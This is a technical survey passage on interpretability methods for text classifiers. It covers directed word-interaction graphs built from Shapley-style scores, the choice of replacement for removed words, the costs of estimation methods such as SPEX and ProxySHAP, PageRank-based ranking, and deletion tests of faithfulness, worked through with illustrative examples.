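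Their own score, RIFT, uses the same attention graph but considers only the best single route from a token to the answer. It treats each weight c as an electrical connection with resistance 1/c and picks the route with the lowest total resistance, so one weak connection is enough to make a route poor.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
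| Follow two linked records | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Attention rollout and attention flow largely measured token position. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. These models process text from left to right, so an early token has far more routes to the answer than a late one. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. Methods that add up all routes therefore give early tokens higher scores, regardless of what the tokens mean.

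The position effect shouldn't carry over to BERT in the same form, because every token can attend to every other and all tokens therefore have equally many routes to the marker. But rollout also did poorly in You and colleagues' BERT classifiers, where its correlations with leave-one-out were only 0.08 and 0.04. They point out that rollout ignores the values passed between tokens and the processing between attention steps.

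RIFT's results show that attention weights contain information about influence. In the Wikipedia task, it ranked the word containing the answer first in 115 of 128 prompts. But these tasks require the model to copy a single token from the prompt, and the best route from that token was nearly always a single jump to the answer position. A sentiment classifier has to combine evidence from many words, so a single-route score may work less well. Jin and colleagues also tested only a token's influence on the answer, not whether the route from "not" to "funny" predicts how much "not" changes the contribution of "funny".

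### Graphs of the network's parts

Other graphs connect parts of the network. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe attribution graphs in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The nodes in these graphs are learned features, and an arrow represents the influence of one feature on another in a later layer. The direction is unambiguous because the calculation runs from earlier layers to later ones. The first version left out how the network computes its attention, which matters for word interactions because tokens exchange information through attention. A later update added a way to include this computation.

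Even a graph that closely follows a model's calculation can give credit to components that have little to do with the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace a model's output back through its components while holding the attention weights fixed. Within layers, their scores for the connections between components had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the effects of cutting those connections. But in GPT-2, an early language model, components in the first layer received high credit for every prompt, whether or not it contained the task under study.

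The task was to complete a sentence such as "Bob gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned. The researchers compared these prompts with similar ones that removed the task. Without the task, the components that earlier experiments had identified as important appeared in the traced connections 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the third to seventh layers, while first-layer components hardly changed. The equivalent check for a review would be to replace "not" with a neutral word and redraw the graph. Any strong arrows between the remaining words that were supposed to depend on the negation but stayed the same would be suspect.

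## Removing a word, and the cost of measuring every pair

Every arrow depends on what replaces the removed words. A neutral placeholder has been enough so far, but a different replacement can change the size of an interaction and even its sign. The number of incomplete texts to score also grows quickly with the length of the review, so practical methods rely on sampling and reusing results.

### What stands in for a missing word

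Take "the issue of faith is not explored deeply", an example from Lu and colleagues, and suppose that only "the issue of faith" remains. They compare four ways of filling the gap. The second and third texts below are theirs, and the fourth is invented:

| Stand-in for the four missing words | What the classifier reads |
| --- | --- |
| padding tokens | "the issue of faith", then four padding tokens |
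| words drawn at random from the training text | "the issue of faith time changer may not" |
| words proposed by a general language model | "the issue of faith is not very important" |
| words proposed by a model trained on the classifier's own data | "the issue of faith is never really resolved" |

Masoomi and colleagues use a variant of the first option, replacing the numbers that represent a missing word with zeros. According to the appendix on their experiments, they do this for all text, although they define v for the "surprisingly awful" review as an average over completions that fit the remaining words.

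Filling the gaps with padding or zeros gives one fixed text for each selection of words, so one classifier run is enough. With random words, v is an average over many possible texts, and each run samples only one of them. The same should be true of a language model, which could fill the gaps in many ways. However, Lu and colleagues take only the most likely word for each gap, so their result depends on a single completion.

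### One pair, two replacements

For "not funny", suppose a language model fills the gaps with the words shown here. The probabilities of Negative are again invented:

| Words kept | With padding | With a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | "very good": 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.6 | "not good": 0.95 |
| "funny" | 0.1 | "very funny": 0.10 |
| "not" and "funny" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mixed difference | 0.7 | −0.1 |

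Both columns use the same classifier. With padding, "not" has nothing to negate until "funny" appears, so the two words interact strongly. The language model supplies "good", which "not" can already negate, so adding "funny" doesn't make the text more negative. Switching from padding to the language model changes both ASIV arrows from 0.35 to −0.05 and the bivariate arrow not→funny from 0.15 to −0.025, while funny→not stays at 0.40.

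The result also depends on which word the language model proposes. If the model had completed "not" with "bad", and the classifier gave "not bad" a probability of 0.2, the mixed difference would be 0.65. Using only the most likely completion is risky because a small change in the language model could reverse an arrow's sign.

### Should the replacement fit the remaining words?

Lu and colleagues argue that the altered text should resemble the classifier's training data. A text such as "the issue of faith time changer may not" is unlike anything in that data, so its score may not reflect how the classifier uses context in real reviews. A general language model produces more fluent text, but it may still be unlike the film reviews the classifier learned from. They therefore also train a language model on those reviews, although they note that having limited text to train on limits the quality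 of its proposals.

The main objection is that a fitting replacement can restore the removed information. In the third text of the first table, the language model put back "is not", two of the four missing words. The classifier's input still contains "not", so this comparison can't show what "not" contributes. Random sampling also happened to produce a "not", but over many draws it would do so only as often as the word occurs in the training text.

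Replacing removed words with ones that fit the context can give credit to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier gives Negative a probability of 0.9 if a text contains "awful", 0.1 if it contains "great" and 0.5 otherwise. In "truly awful", the word "truly" has no effect. But if a language model completes "truly" as "truly great" and an empty text as "a film", then "truly" alone has a value of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. "Awful" alone and the full text both have a value of 0.4, so the mixed difference is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the graph would show an interaction between "truly" and "awful". Padding, or random words drawn without regard to "truly", would give "truly" a contribution of zero in every context.

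In Lu and colleagues' own tests, no replacement was best for every classifier and dataset, so the dispute remains unsettled. They suggest that random words work well in short reviews, where the result can still look natural. For example, random replacement changed "the cast is uniformly excellent and relaxed" to "the movie is uniformly excellent and predictable". In long reviews, it is more likely to produce incoherent text.

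The choice of replacement depends on what the graph should explain. Replacements that ignore the remaining words are easier to defend for a graph of what the classifier computes, because a word the classifier doesn't use can't receive credit. Replacements that fit the context show how the actual words differ from likely alternatives, which is partly a fact about language. In either case, an arrow is more trustworthy if it keeps its sign under two different replacements.

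### One measurement, many arrows

Once the replacement for a removed word is fixed, computing the arrows exactly requires the classifier's score for every subset of the words. A 20-word review has 1,048,576 subsets and a 100-word review has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so longer texts require estimates.

Masoomi and colleagues' sampling algorithm handles one target word at a time. For the target "buy" in "you might not buy the ideas", it shuffles the six words and keeps only those that come before "buy" in the shuffled order, such as "ideas", "not" and "you". It runs the classifier on these words with and without "buy" and takes the difference. It adds this difference to the totals for ideas→buy, not→buy and you→buy, and adds nothing to might→buy or the→buy. After 1,000 shuffles, it divides each total by 1,000 and moves on to the next target.

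The same runs also give the target's ordinary Shapley value. Because about half the shuffles contribute nothing to a given arrow, Masoomi and colleagues say the arrows need twice as many samples as the Shapley values for the same accuracy. Arrows into the same word also share sampling errors, because one unusual difference affects the arrows from all the source words present in that shuffle.

Their second algorithm shares results more widely. It builds on KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values by regression:

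1. Draw random selections of words and run the classifier on each.
2. Fit a weighted linear model to the outputs, so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values.
3. For the arrows out of "not", set the recorded output to zero for every selection without "not", and fit the model again.
4. Repeat the third step for each of the other words.

Only the first step runs the classifier. The later fits reuse its outputs and most of the regression arithmetic, so each additional source word adds little computation. The number of classifier runs does not have to grow with the number of arrows, although a longer text may need more runs to reach the same accuracy.

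Lu and colleagues instead estimate every ASIV arrow separately, with 500 samples of four classifier outputs each. For a text of n words, the totals are:

| Method | Classifier runs | 20 words | 100 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bivariate Shapley value, sampling | 2,000 × n | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Bivariate Shapley value, regression | chosen in advance, e.g. 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| ASIV, each arrow separately | 2,000 × n × (n − 1) | 760,000 | 19,800,000 |

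Estimating only one ASIV arrow per pair would halve the number of runs in the last row, since both arrows have the same true value, but that number would still grow with the square of the text's length. Lu and colleagues' shorter reviews average about 19 words, so the 1,000 they tested would take roughly 700 million runs for each combination of classifier and replacement. For the longer Yelp reviews, they tested only 100 texts of at most about 100 words.

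### Published running times

Masoomi and colleagues published these times for IMDB reviews of up to 400 tokens in 2022:

| Method | Seconds per review |
| --- | --- |
| Shapley values, regression | 0.40 |
| Shapley values, sampling | 103 |
| Bivariate Shapley value, regression | 1.9 |
| Bivariate Shapley value, sampling | 207 |
| Shapley interaction index, regression | 160 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, sampling | 1,279 |

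The computers had Intel Xeon Gold 6132 processors and, for this dataset, Nvidia Tesla V100 graphics processors. The classifier was a recurrent network with a single layer of 500 units, which is much smaller than BERT, so the ratios between the methods' running times are more informative than the times themselves. Sampling the bivariate values took twice as long as sampling the single-word values. Regression was about a hundred times faster than sampling but slightly less accurate.

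The Shapley–Taylor time is less certain because it averages five reviews instead of 500. It also doesn't show that symmetric scores are inherently slower, since the Shapley interaction index is symmetric too and took less time than the sampled bivariate values. The team's own Shapley–Taylor program drew 200 samples for each entry of the matrix, whereas its program for the bivariate value shared samples among arrows.

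### Interactions in texts of hundreds of words

Each run takes far more compute with a large language model, so newer methods are designed to get as much information as possible from a limited number of runs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions have much effect on the output, and that each of these involves only a few words. Its settings suit groups of up to about five words.

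SPEX describes v as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. The term for a group T has a fixed size F(T), and its sign flips each time one of the group's words goes missing. For "not funny", using the padding values, the size of the pair's term is

F("not", "funny") = (0 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.175.

Multiplying this number by four gives the mixed difference, 0.7. In longer texts, four times a pair's term equals its Banzhaf interaction index. Each term belongs to an unordered group of words, so SPEX has one number for "not" and "funny" rather than a separate arrow for each direction.

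SPEX finds the large terms without checking every group. It chooses which words to blank out using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals. An important group leaves a recognizable pattern of sign changes across the outputs, and a decoder identifies the group from that pattern. The standard settings need 21,504 runs for a text of 20 words, 31,488 for 100 words and 43,008 for 1,000 words. Making separate ASIV estimates for 1,000 words would take about two billion runs.

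Kang and colleagues tested how well their approximation predicts a classifier's output when random words are missing. They measure accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The classifier was DistilBERT, with 20 reviews in each length group:

| Words in review | Single-word scores | Scores for words and pairs | SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
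| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | too slow | 0.87 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | too slow | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 |

The middle columns use Banzhaf values and their extension to pairs, fitted to give the most accurate approximation. In reviews of up to 63 words, most of the improvement over single words comes from adding pairs, and larger groups add only a little. This is encouraging for graphs of word pairs, at least for short reviews and this classifier.

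However, the test removes each word with a probability of one half. In a 1,000-word review, nearly all test texts keep between 450 and 550 words, so a high R² is weak evidence of accuracy for small changes to the complete review. R² was also lower for a large language model, ranging from 0.48 to 0.67 when the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered questions about passages of 32 to 1,023 words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as easy to transfer to other models but notes that its developers have tested it on only a handful of datasets.

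SPEX doesn't need access to a model's internal workings. Kang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o mini, using the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" to a modified trolley problem. The runaway trolley is heading away from the people on the track, yet the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest the model may have been following the familiar version of the puzzle.

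### Decision trees in place of the classifier

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) further reduce the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important group of words usually contains smaller important groups. In 20 film reviews and 20 image-captioning examples, they removed one word or image patch at a time from the largest interactions. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were also among the largest interactions.

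ProxySPEX runs the model on random selections of words and trains many small decision trees to predict the model's output from which words remain. One tree for "not funny" could split first on whether "not" is present and then on whether "funny" is, giving four end points with the values 0, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.4. ProxySPEX then calculates interactions from the trees, which take little computation to analyse.

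In tests on reviews of 256 to 512 words and on three other datasets, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model with single-word scores. For DistilBERT, which runs quickly, total time fell only about threefold because fitting the trees also takes time. The trees did poorly in simulations where groups of five mattered but smaller groups within them did not.

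Software has also made these calculations easier. The open-source library shapiq, released in 2024, provides a common set of programs and test problems for Shapley interactions. Kang and colleagues note that its original test problems had at most 20 inputs. In 2026, Thies and colleagues built on the library to test ProxySHAP, a tree-based method that also handles problems with more than 1,000 inputs.

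ProxySHAP calculates interaction indices exactly for its trees, but the trees only approximate the classifier. An optional correction estimates the interactions in the difference between the classifier's real outputs and the trees' predictions. The correction removes bias but adds random error, which grows with the number of words and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is very large.

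Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ (a regression method for interactions), often by a factor of ten or more. But many of the datasets were tables of numbers or categories. The tests had at most 25 inputs when finding the true values required running the model on every selection, so they offer little direct evidence of accuracy on long reviews.

SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP all compute symmetric scores, but a tree-based approximation could also produce bivariate Shapley values. Each end point of a tree lists the words that must be present and those that must be missing. To calculate the arrows out of "not", one would drop the end points that require "not" to be missing, add "not" to the required words of the rest, and then calculate ordinary Shapley values. This would take no more classifier runs, but errors in the trees would carry over to the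 arrows.

ASIV is easier still, because ProxySHAP already covers the equivalent chaining interaction index and calculates one value per pair.

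## Reading the graph

Researchers use the finished matrix to explain the classifier's decision in several ways. They look for words with arrows in only one direction, treat near-zero arrows as signs of redundancy, rank the words with an algorithm designed for web pages, and merge words into phrases. Each method relies on assumptions that may not hold for a real classifier.

### Sources and sinks

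A source is a node with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and a sink has incoming arrows but no outgoing ones. Masoomi and colleagues treat sinks as the most influential words and sources as the least influential in graphs of bivariate Shapley values, such as the one for the "worst; surprisingly awful" review.

Suppose a review consists of "dull", "awful" and "terrible". Let v be 0.2 for "dull" alone and 0.4 for any selection that includes "awful" or "terrible". In a three-word text, contexts of one word have a weight of 1/6 and contexts of two words have a weight of 1/3, so

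E(awful|dull) = 1/6 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 1/3 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0.033

E(dull|awful) = 1/6 × (0.4 − 0.4) + 1/3 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0.

The other arrows follow in the same way:

| Arrows | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| dull→awful, dull→terrible | 0.033 |
| awful→dull, terrible→dull | 0 |
| awful→terrible, terrible→awful | 0 |

"Dull" is a source, and "awful" and "terrible" are sinks.

If adding a word never lowers v, there is good reason to call sinks influential. Every term in E(i|j) is then zero or positive, so a missing arrow j→i means that i adds nothing in any context containing j. If "awful" has no outgoing arrows, adding the rest of the review to it word by word doesn't change the score. A sink therefore produces the full score by itself. However, the decision may not depend on the sink. Deleting "awful" leaves v at 0.4 because "terrible" is still there.

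An important word doesn't have to be a sink. Suppose a classifier only adds up the fixed effects of three words, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each arrow's weight is half the effect of the word it points to, so all six arrows are present. The graph therefore has no sources or sinks, even though one word supplies 60% of the score.

### Redundancy and the second graph

Masoomi and colleagues call token i directionally redundant with respect to j if E(i|j) = 0. If E(j|i) is also zero, i and j are mutually redundant. In the example, "dull" is redundant given "awful" but not the reverse, while "awful" and "terrible" are mutually redundant.

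To find such relations, they draw a second graph, the redundancy graph, which keeps only the arrows whose weights are zero or close to it. An arrow j→i now means that i is redundant once j is present, so sources and sinks swap roles:

| | Weighted graph | Redundancy graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow j→i | i contributes when j is present | i adds almost nothing when j is present |
| "dull" | source | sink |
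| "awful" and "terrible" | two sinks | one source, after merging |

Merging combines a group of words into a single node when a chain of arrows leads from every word in the group to every other. Here the merged node "awful/terrible" has one arrow, to "dull". The sources of the merged graph are the words, or groups of words, that make others redundant.

If adding a word never lowers v, two mutually redundant words i and j can replace each other without changing the score, because v(T with i) = v(T with i and j) = v(T with j) for any context T.

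### When redundancy carries over

If "terrible" is redundant given "awful", and "dull" is redundant given "terrible", one would expect "dull" to be redundant given "awful". Masoomi and colleagues prove a theorem about such chains. Consider the path j→i→k. Suppose that adding i to a context containing j never changes v by more than ε₁, and that adding k to a context containing i never changes v by more than ε₂. Then

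|E(k|j)| ≤ 1/2 × (2ε₁ + ε₂).

The proof has two cases. If the context already contains i, adding k changes the score by at most ε₂. If it doesn't, one can add i, add k, and then remove i. The two steps involving i change the score by at most ε₁ each, and the step involving k changes it by at most ε₂.

The published version has d!/2 in place of 1/2, where d is the number of tokens. The proof gives the sum of the Shapley weights of the contexts that contain j as d!/2, but the sum is 1/2. The published bound is true but far too loose. For six tokens, d!/2 is 360, so when ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01, the published bound on the arrow's weight is 10.8, while the corrected bound is 0.015. A limit of 10.8 doesn't constrain a probability, which can't exceed 1.

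When both ε₁ and ε₂ are zero, E(k|j) must also be zero, so redundancy carries along the path. But the theorem requires limits on a word's effect in every context, whereas an arrow gives only a weighted sum of those effects. Masoomi and colleagues derive the limits from the sum by assuming that adding words never lowers v. Their example of such a score is mutual information, the amount of information that a set of inputs gives about the label. However, adding words can lower a classifier's probability for its predicted label.

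Negation shows how the chain can break. Extend "not funny" to "not very funny", and suppose "very" makes no difference once "not" is present:

| Words kept | v without "very" | v with "very" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none of the others | 0 | 0.15 |
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "funny" | −0.4 | −0.45 |
| "not" and "funny" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The three relevant arrows are

E(very|not) = 0

E(funny|very) = 1/6 × (−0.45 − 0.15) + 1/3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0

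E(funny|not) = 1/6 × (0.4 − 0.1) + 1/3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15.

The redundancy graph has the arrows not→very and very→funny but not the arrow not→funny, so redundancy is not transitive. The arrow very→funny is also misleading. When "very" is present, "funny" lowers v by 0.6 if "not" is absent and raises it by 0.3 if "not" is present. These effects cancel only because of their weights, but the arrow suggests that "funny" adds nothing.

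### Choosing the threshold

The estimated values of arrows are rarely exactly zero, so the redundancy graph needs a threshold. Masoomi and colleagues use 0.00001 for all their datasets, which generally keeps about half of all possible arrows. They compare setting the threshold to trading off sensitivity and specificity in a medical test, because a higher threshold catches more real redundancies but also more false ones. They suggest choosing the threshold with validation data or by plotting how the number of arrows grows with it.

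A threshold of 0.05 would be too high for the review "dull, awful, terrible". All six arrows would count as redundant, and "dull" would seem interchangeable with "awful", although "dull" alone produces only half the score. The right threshold also depends on the length of the text. If 400 words each contribute 0.001 to an additive score of 0.4, every arrow weighs 0.0005. A threshold of 0.001 would then make all the words mutually redundant, but keeping only one would reduce the score from 0.4 to 0.001.

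A very low threshold offers some protection against cancellation, but only when the arrows come from random sampling rather than exact calculation. In "not very funny", an estimate of very→funny from 1,000 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.01, a thousand times the threshold, so random error alone would almost always keep the estimate above it. Near-zero arrows in a sampled graph are therefore more likely to come from words that hardly changed the score in any sampled context.

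Masoomi and colleagues also say that, by the theorem, redundancy carries along short paths when the threshold is above zero. But a small arrow doesn't guarantee the limits the theorem needs, even if adding words never lowers v. In a 20-word text, a context of nine or ten words has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million, so a word could change the score greatly in one such context without raising the arrow above 0.00001.

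### Ranking words with a random walk

Few words are perfect sinks, so Masoomi and colleagues use PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to measure how close each word comes to being one. It imagines a walker moving around the graph:

1. The walker starts at any word.
2. With a probability of 0.85, the walker follows an outgoing arrow. An arrow with twice the weight is twice as likely to be chosen.
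3. Otherwise, the walker jumps to a word picked at random.
4. The walker repeats the second and third steps many times. A word's score is the share of time spent there.

This is the usual convention, used for example in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* (Grolmusz, 2012). The appendix to Masoomi and colleagues' paper swaps the two probabilities, probably by mistake, because a walker who jumped 85% of the time would largely ignore the arrows.

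The additive classifier with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 shows what the ranking measures. Arrows into the three words weigh 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Without random jumps, the walker moves with these probabilities:

| From the word worth | To 0.6 | To 0.3 | To 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | – | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 6/7 | – | 1/7 |
| 0.1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |

For an additive classifier whose effects are positive and sum to 1, the walker's share of time at a word with effect a is proportional to a × (1 − a). Effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, or shares of about 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17 after dividing by their sum. With the random jumps, the scores are about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. They rank the words by their individual effects, even though the words don't interact.

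Lu and colleagues apply PageRank to ASIV graphs. If no arrow is negative, PageRank on an exact ASIV graph roughly ranks words by how much they interact with the rest of the text. This is because the exact arrows between two words are equal in both directions, so the graph is effectively undirected. Grolmusz notes that on a connected undirected graph, a random walk without jumps generally settles in proportion to each node's number of connections. In a weighted graph, the total weight of the connections replaces their number. Random jumps pull the scores closer together. For an additive classifier, all ASIV arrows are zero, so the three words would tie even though one has six times the effect of another.

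### What to do with negative arrows

A walker cannot follow an arrow with a negative probability. This is a known problem in research on social networks, where links can represent distrust as well as trust. *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) notes that most ranking algorithms for ordinary networks can't handle negative values directly. The simplest fix is to delete the negative links, but *A Framework of Algorithms* (2012), which ranks people in trust networks, warns that ignoring negative relationships may give poor rankings.

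Masoomi and colleagues instead replace every weight x with softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive:

| Weight | −0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After softplus | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

This keeps the weights in order but raises the weight of a missing arrow from zero to 0.69, so the walker is almost as likely to follow a missing arrow as one whose original weight was 0.3. Sinks disappear because every word now has a sizeable arrow to every other word. In the additive example, the scores without jumps move closer together, from 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17 to about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

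The ranking is worse for the review "dull, awful, terrible". If a walker who reaches a sink jumps to a random word, ordinary PageRank scores "dull" at 0.26 and the other two words at 0.37 each. After softplus, the two arrows out of any word have equal weights, so all three words tie at 0.33 and the ranking no longer distinguishes the source, "dull", from the sinks. Longer texts need not produce exact ties, but Masoomi and colleagues did see words with identical scores. They use single-word scores to solve this, making the random jumps favour words with high Shapley values. Here, that would put "awful" and "terrible" ahead.

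Because softplus makes the weights so similar, a word's rank in a long text depends mostly on the sum of its incoming arrows. Each context counts in that sum once for every word it contains, so the result is close to another single-word score, similar to the Shapley value but with more weight on large contexts. Softplus also ranks a word with incoming arrows of −0.4 below a word with no effect, so the ranking measures support for the predicted label rather than influence in either direction.

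Lu and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they handle negative arrows before running PageRank, and the choice could matter a great deal. For "you might not buy the ideas", 7 of the 30 ASIV arrows are negative, compared with 22 of 30 for the bivariate Shapley value and 24 of 30 for the Shapley interaction index, counting each pair twice.

In the bivariate matrix, deleting the negative arrows leaves "the" with the largest incoming total, 0.034. Taking absolute values instead puts "you" first, with 0.145. Neither choice ranks "not" first, although it is the word that makes the sentence negative. The comparison between methods therefore depends partly on how negative arrows are handled, a step the paper leaves out.

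### From word pairs to phrase pairs

A graph of n words has n × (n − 1) possible arrows, which is 30 for 6 words, 380 for 20 and 9,900 for 100. Baniecki and colleagues note that pairwise scores become hard to interpret as the number of inputs grows. One solution is to group the words into phrases.

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, developed a way to do this for tasks with two texts, such as checking a claim against evidence:

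1. Keep only the arrows between tokens in different texts.
2. Use the Louvain algorithm to divide the tokens into communities with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them.
3. Join neighbouring tokens from the same community into phrases.
4. Pair each phrase in one text with each phrase in the other, and add up the arrows between them.

The Louvain algorithm starts with each token in its own community. It moves tokens between communities as long as this increases modularity, the amount by which the connections inside communities exceed what chance would produce. It then treats each community as one node and repeats the process.

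The original work uses attention weights, but Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, also applied the method to bivariate Shapley values. They average the arrows between two phrases instead of adding them up, which can reverse a ranking. Two phrases joined by 12 arrows of 0.02 rank above a pair joined by a single arrow of 0.1 if the arrows are added, because they total 0.24, but below it if they are averaged, because their average is only 0.02.

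Grouping could reduce the leakage of single-word effects. The usual version of modularity adjusts for each token's total connections, so a strong word that receives large arrows from all the other tokens doesn't count as specially connected to any of them. But the last step uses the unadjusted weights, so a phrase pair can still score highly just because one of its words has a strong effect by itself.

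Sun and colleagues measured how evenly the importance scores were spread, assuming that an explanation is easier to understand when a few items stand out. Phrase pairs were about as simple as single tokens by this measure, while token pairs were more complex and often did worse than a random baseline. The measure doesn't show whether people understand the phrases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase may start or end in the wrong place and that the method doesn't identify the type of relation, such as whether the phrases are opposites.

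Phrases also tend to include words that contribute little to the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that the Louvain algorithm may be one reason the phrase pairs miss some of what the prediction depends on. The first step would also need a different rule for choosing which arrows to keep for a film review, because a review does not come in two parts.

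*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses phrase pairs to guide a language model in writing an explanation of its answer. It connects the words with two-way links that all start with equal weight, so the model doesn't receive the direction or strength of the original arrows.

### Likely misreadings

An arrow between two words reflects changes in the classifier's score, which can result from any pattern the classifier has learned. Readers may mistake it for a grammatical relation, especially when it joins a negation and an adjective. For example, a classifier that ignores word order gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score and the same graph, although "not" applies to "bad" in the first and to "good" in the second. Even if a classifier uses word order, its arrows may not match the grammar.

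A second mistake is to treat arrows as causes in the world. *Asymmetric Shapley values* criticizes ordinary Shapley values for ignoring all causal structure in the data, and arrows computed with the same averaging ignore it too. Masoomi and colleagues state that their method learns interactions rather than causal dependencies. Yet when discussing a classifier that predicts whether people smoke from the activity of 1,077 genes, they hope that the graphs will help identify how genes interact in smokers and non-smokers. The arrows show how the classifier combines measurements of gene activity, but finding out whether one gene affects another in the body requires biological evidence.

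Bivariate Shapley values and ASIV use only the classifier's outputs for different selections of words, so an arrow such as not→funny doesn't show that BERT passes information from "not" to "funny". For a six-word review, replacing the network with a list of its 64 scores, one for each selection, would give exactly the same graph. Finding the steps that produced a score requires looking inside the network.

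## Tests that delete the words a graph ranks highest

To test whether a directed word graph is faithful, researchers usually rank its individual words, mostly with PageRank, then delete the highest-ranked ones and measure how much the classifier's score falls. In such tests, ASIV beat five rival methods, while the bivariate Shapley value only matched the ordinary Shapley value. These tests mainly measure how well the graphs identify important words, because the ranking leaves out the individual arrows.

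### How to score a deletion

Extend the running example to "this film is not funny", and suppose that the three added words have no effect. The table shows the probability of Negative as words disappear in the order of a good ranking and of a poor one:

| Words deleted | "not", "funny", "film", "this", "is" | "film", "this", "is", "funny", "not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
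| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lu and colleagues use two measures and apply both to the top 20% of the words, which is one word here:

- AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) is the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. The good ranking scores 0.8 and the poor one 0.
- The log-odds measure replaces the top words with padding and takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The good ranking scores ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 and the poor one 0, so lower is better. Despite the name, the formula contains no odds.

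Masoomi and colleagues use two others:

- Accuracy after masking is the share of texts that keep their label. It must refer to the label the classifier first gave, since it reaches 100% for a classifier that is right about only 88.1% of reviews.
- A deletion curve plots a whole column of the table. Its average height is 0.50 for the good ranking and 0.78 for the poor one, and lower is better. An insertion curve starts from a blank text and adds the highest-ranked words first. Here the good ranking averages 0.78 and the poor one 0.50.

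Other researchers use AOPC to mean the average drop in score over several deletion levels. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), for example, averages over the deletion of one, two, three or all of the passages that an explanation cites. Lu and colleagues report the drop at a single level, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls comprehensiveness. Its counterpart, sufficiency, is the drop in score when only the top words are kept.

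### ASIV against five rivals

Lu and colleagues tested 1,000 short film reviews from a collection called SST-2 and 100 Yelp reviews. These are the AOPC scores:

| Method | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HEDGE | 0.0651 | 0.1262 | 0.0459 | 0.0218 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.0761 | 0.0682 | 0.0363 | 0.0549 |
| Archipelago | 0.1055 | 0.0808 | 0.0461 | 0.0356 |
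| Bivariate Shapley value | 0.0787 | 0.0916 | 0.0356 | 0.0162 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.0932 | 0.0845 | 0.0210 | 0.0266 |
| ASIV, random words | 0.1929 | 0.4286 | 0.1151 | 0.1026 |
| ASIV, padding | 0.1484 | 0.1659 | 0.1109 | 0.0608 |
| ASIV, general language model | 0.1558 | 0.3048 | 0.1158 | 0.1529 |
| ASIV, model trained on the reviews | 0.1555 | 0.2945 | 0.1209 | 0.1057 |

Every version of ASIV beat every rival on both AOPC and log-odds. The lead was largest for RoBERTa on SST-2, where the best version had an AOPC of 0.4286 and the best rival, HEDGE, had 0.1262. Their log-odds were −1.41 and −0.28, so the probability typically fell to about 24% of its original value with ASIV and 76% with HEDGE. On SST-2, ASIV also stayed ahead when Lu and colleagues changed the share of words they deleted.

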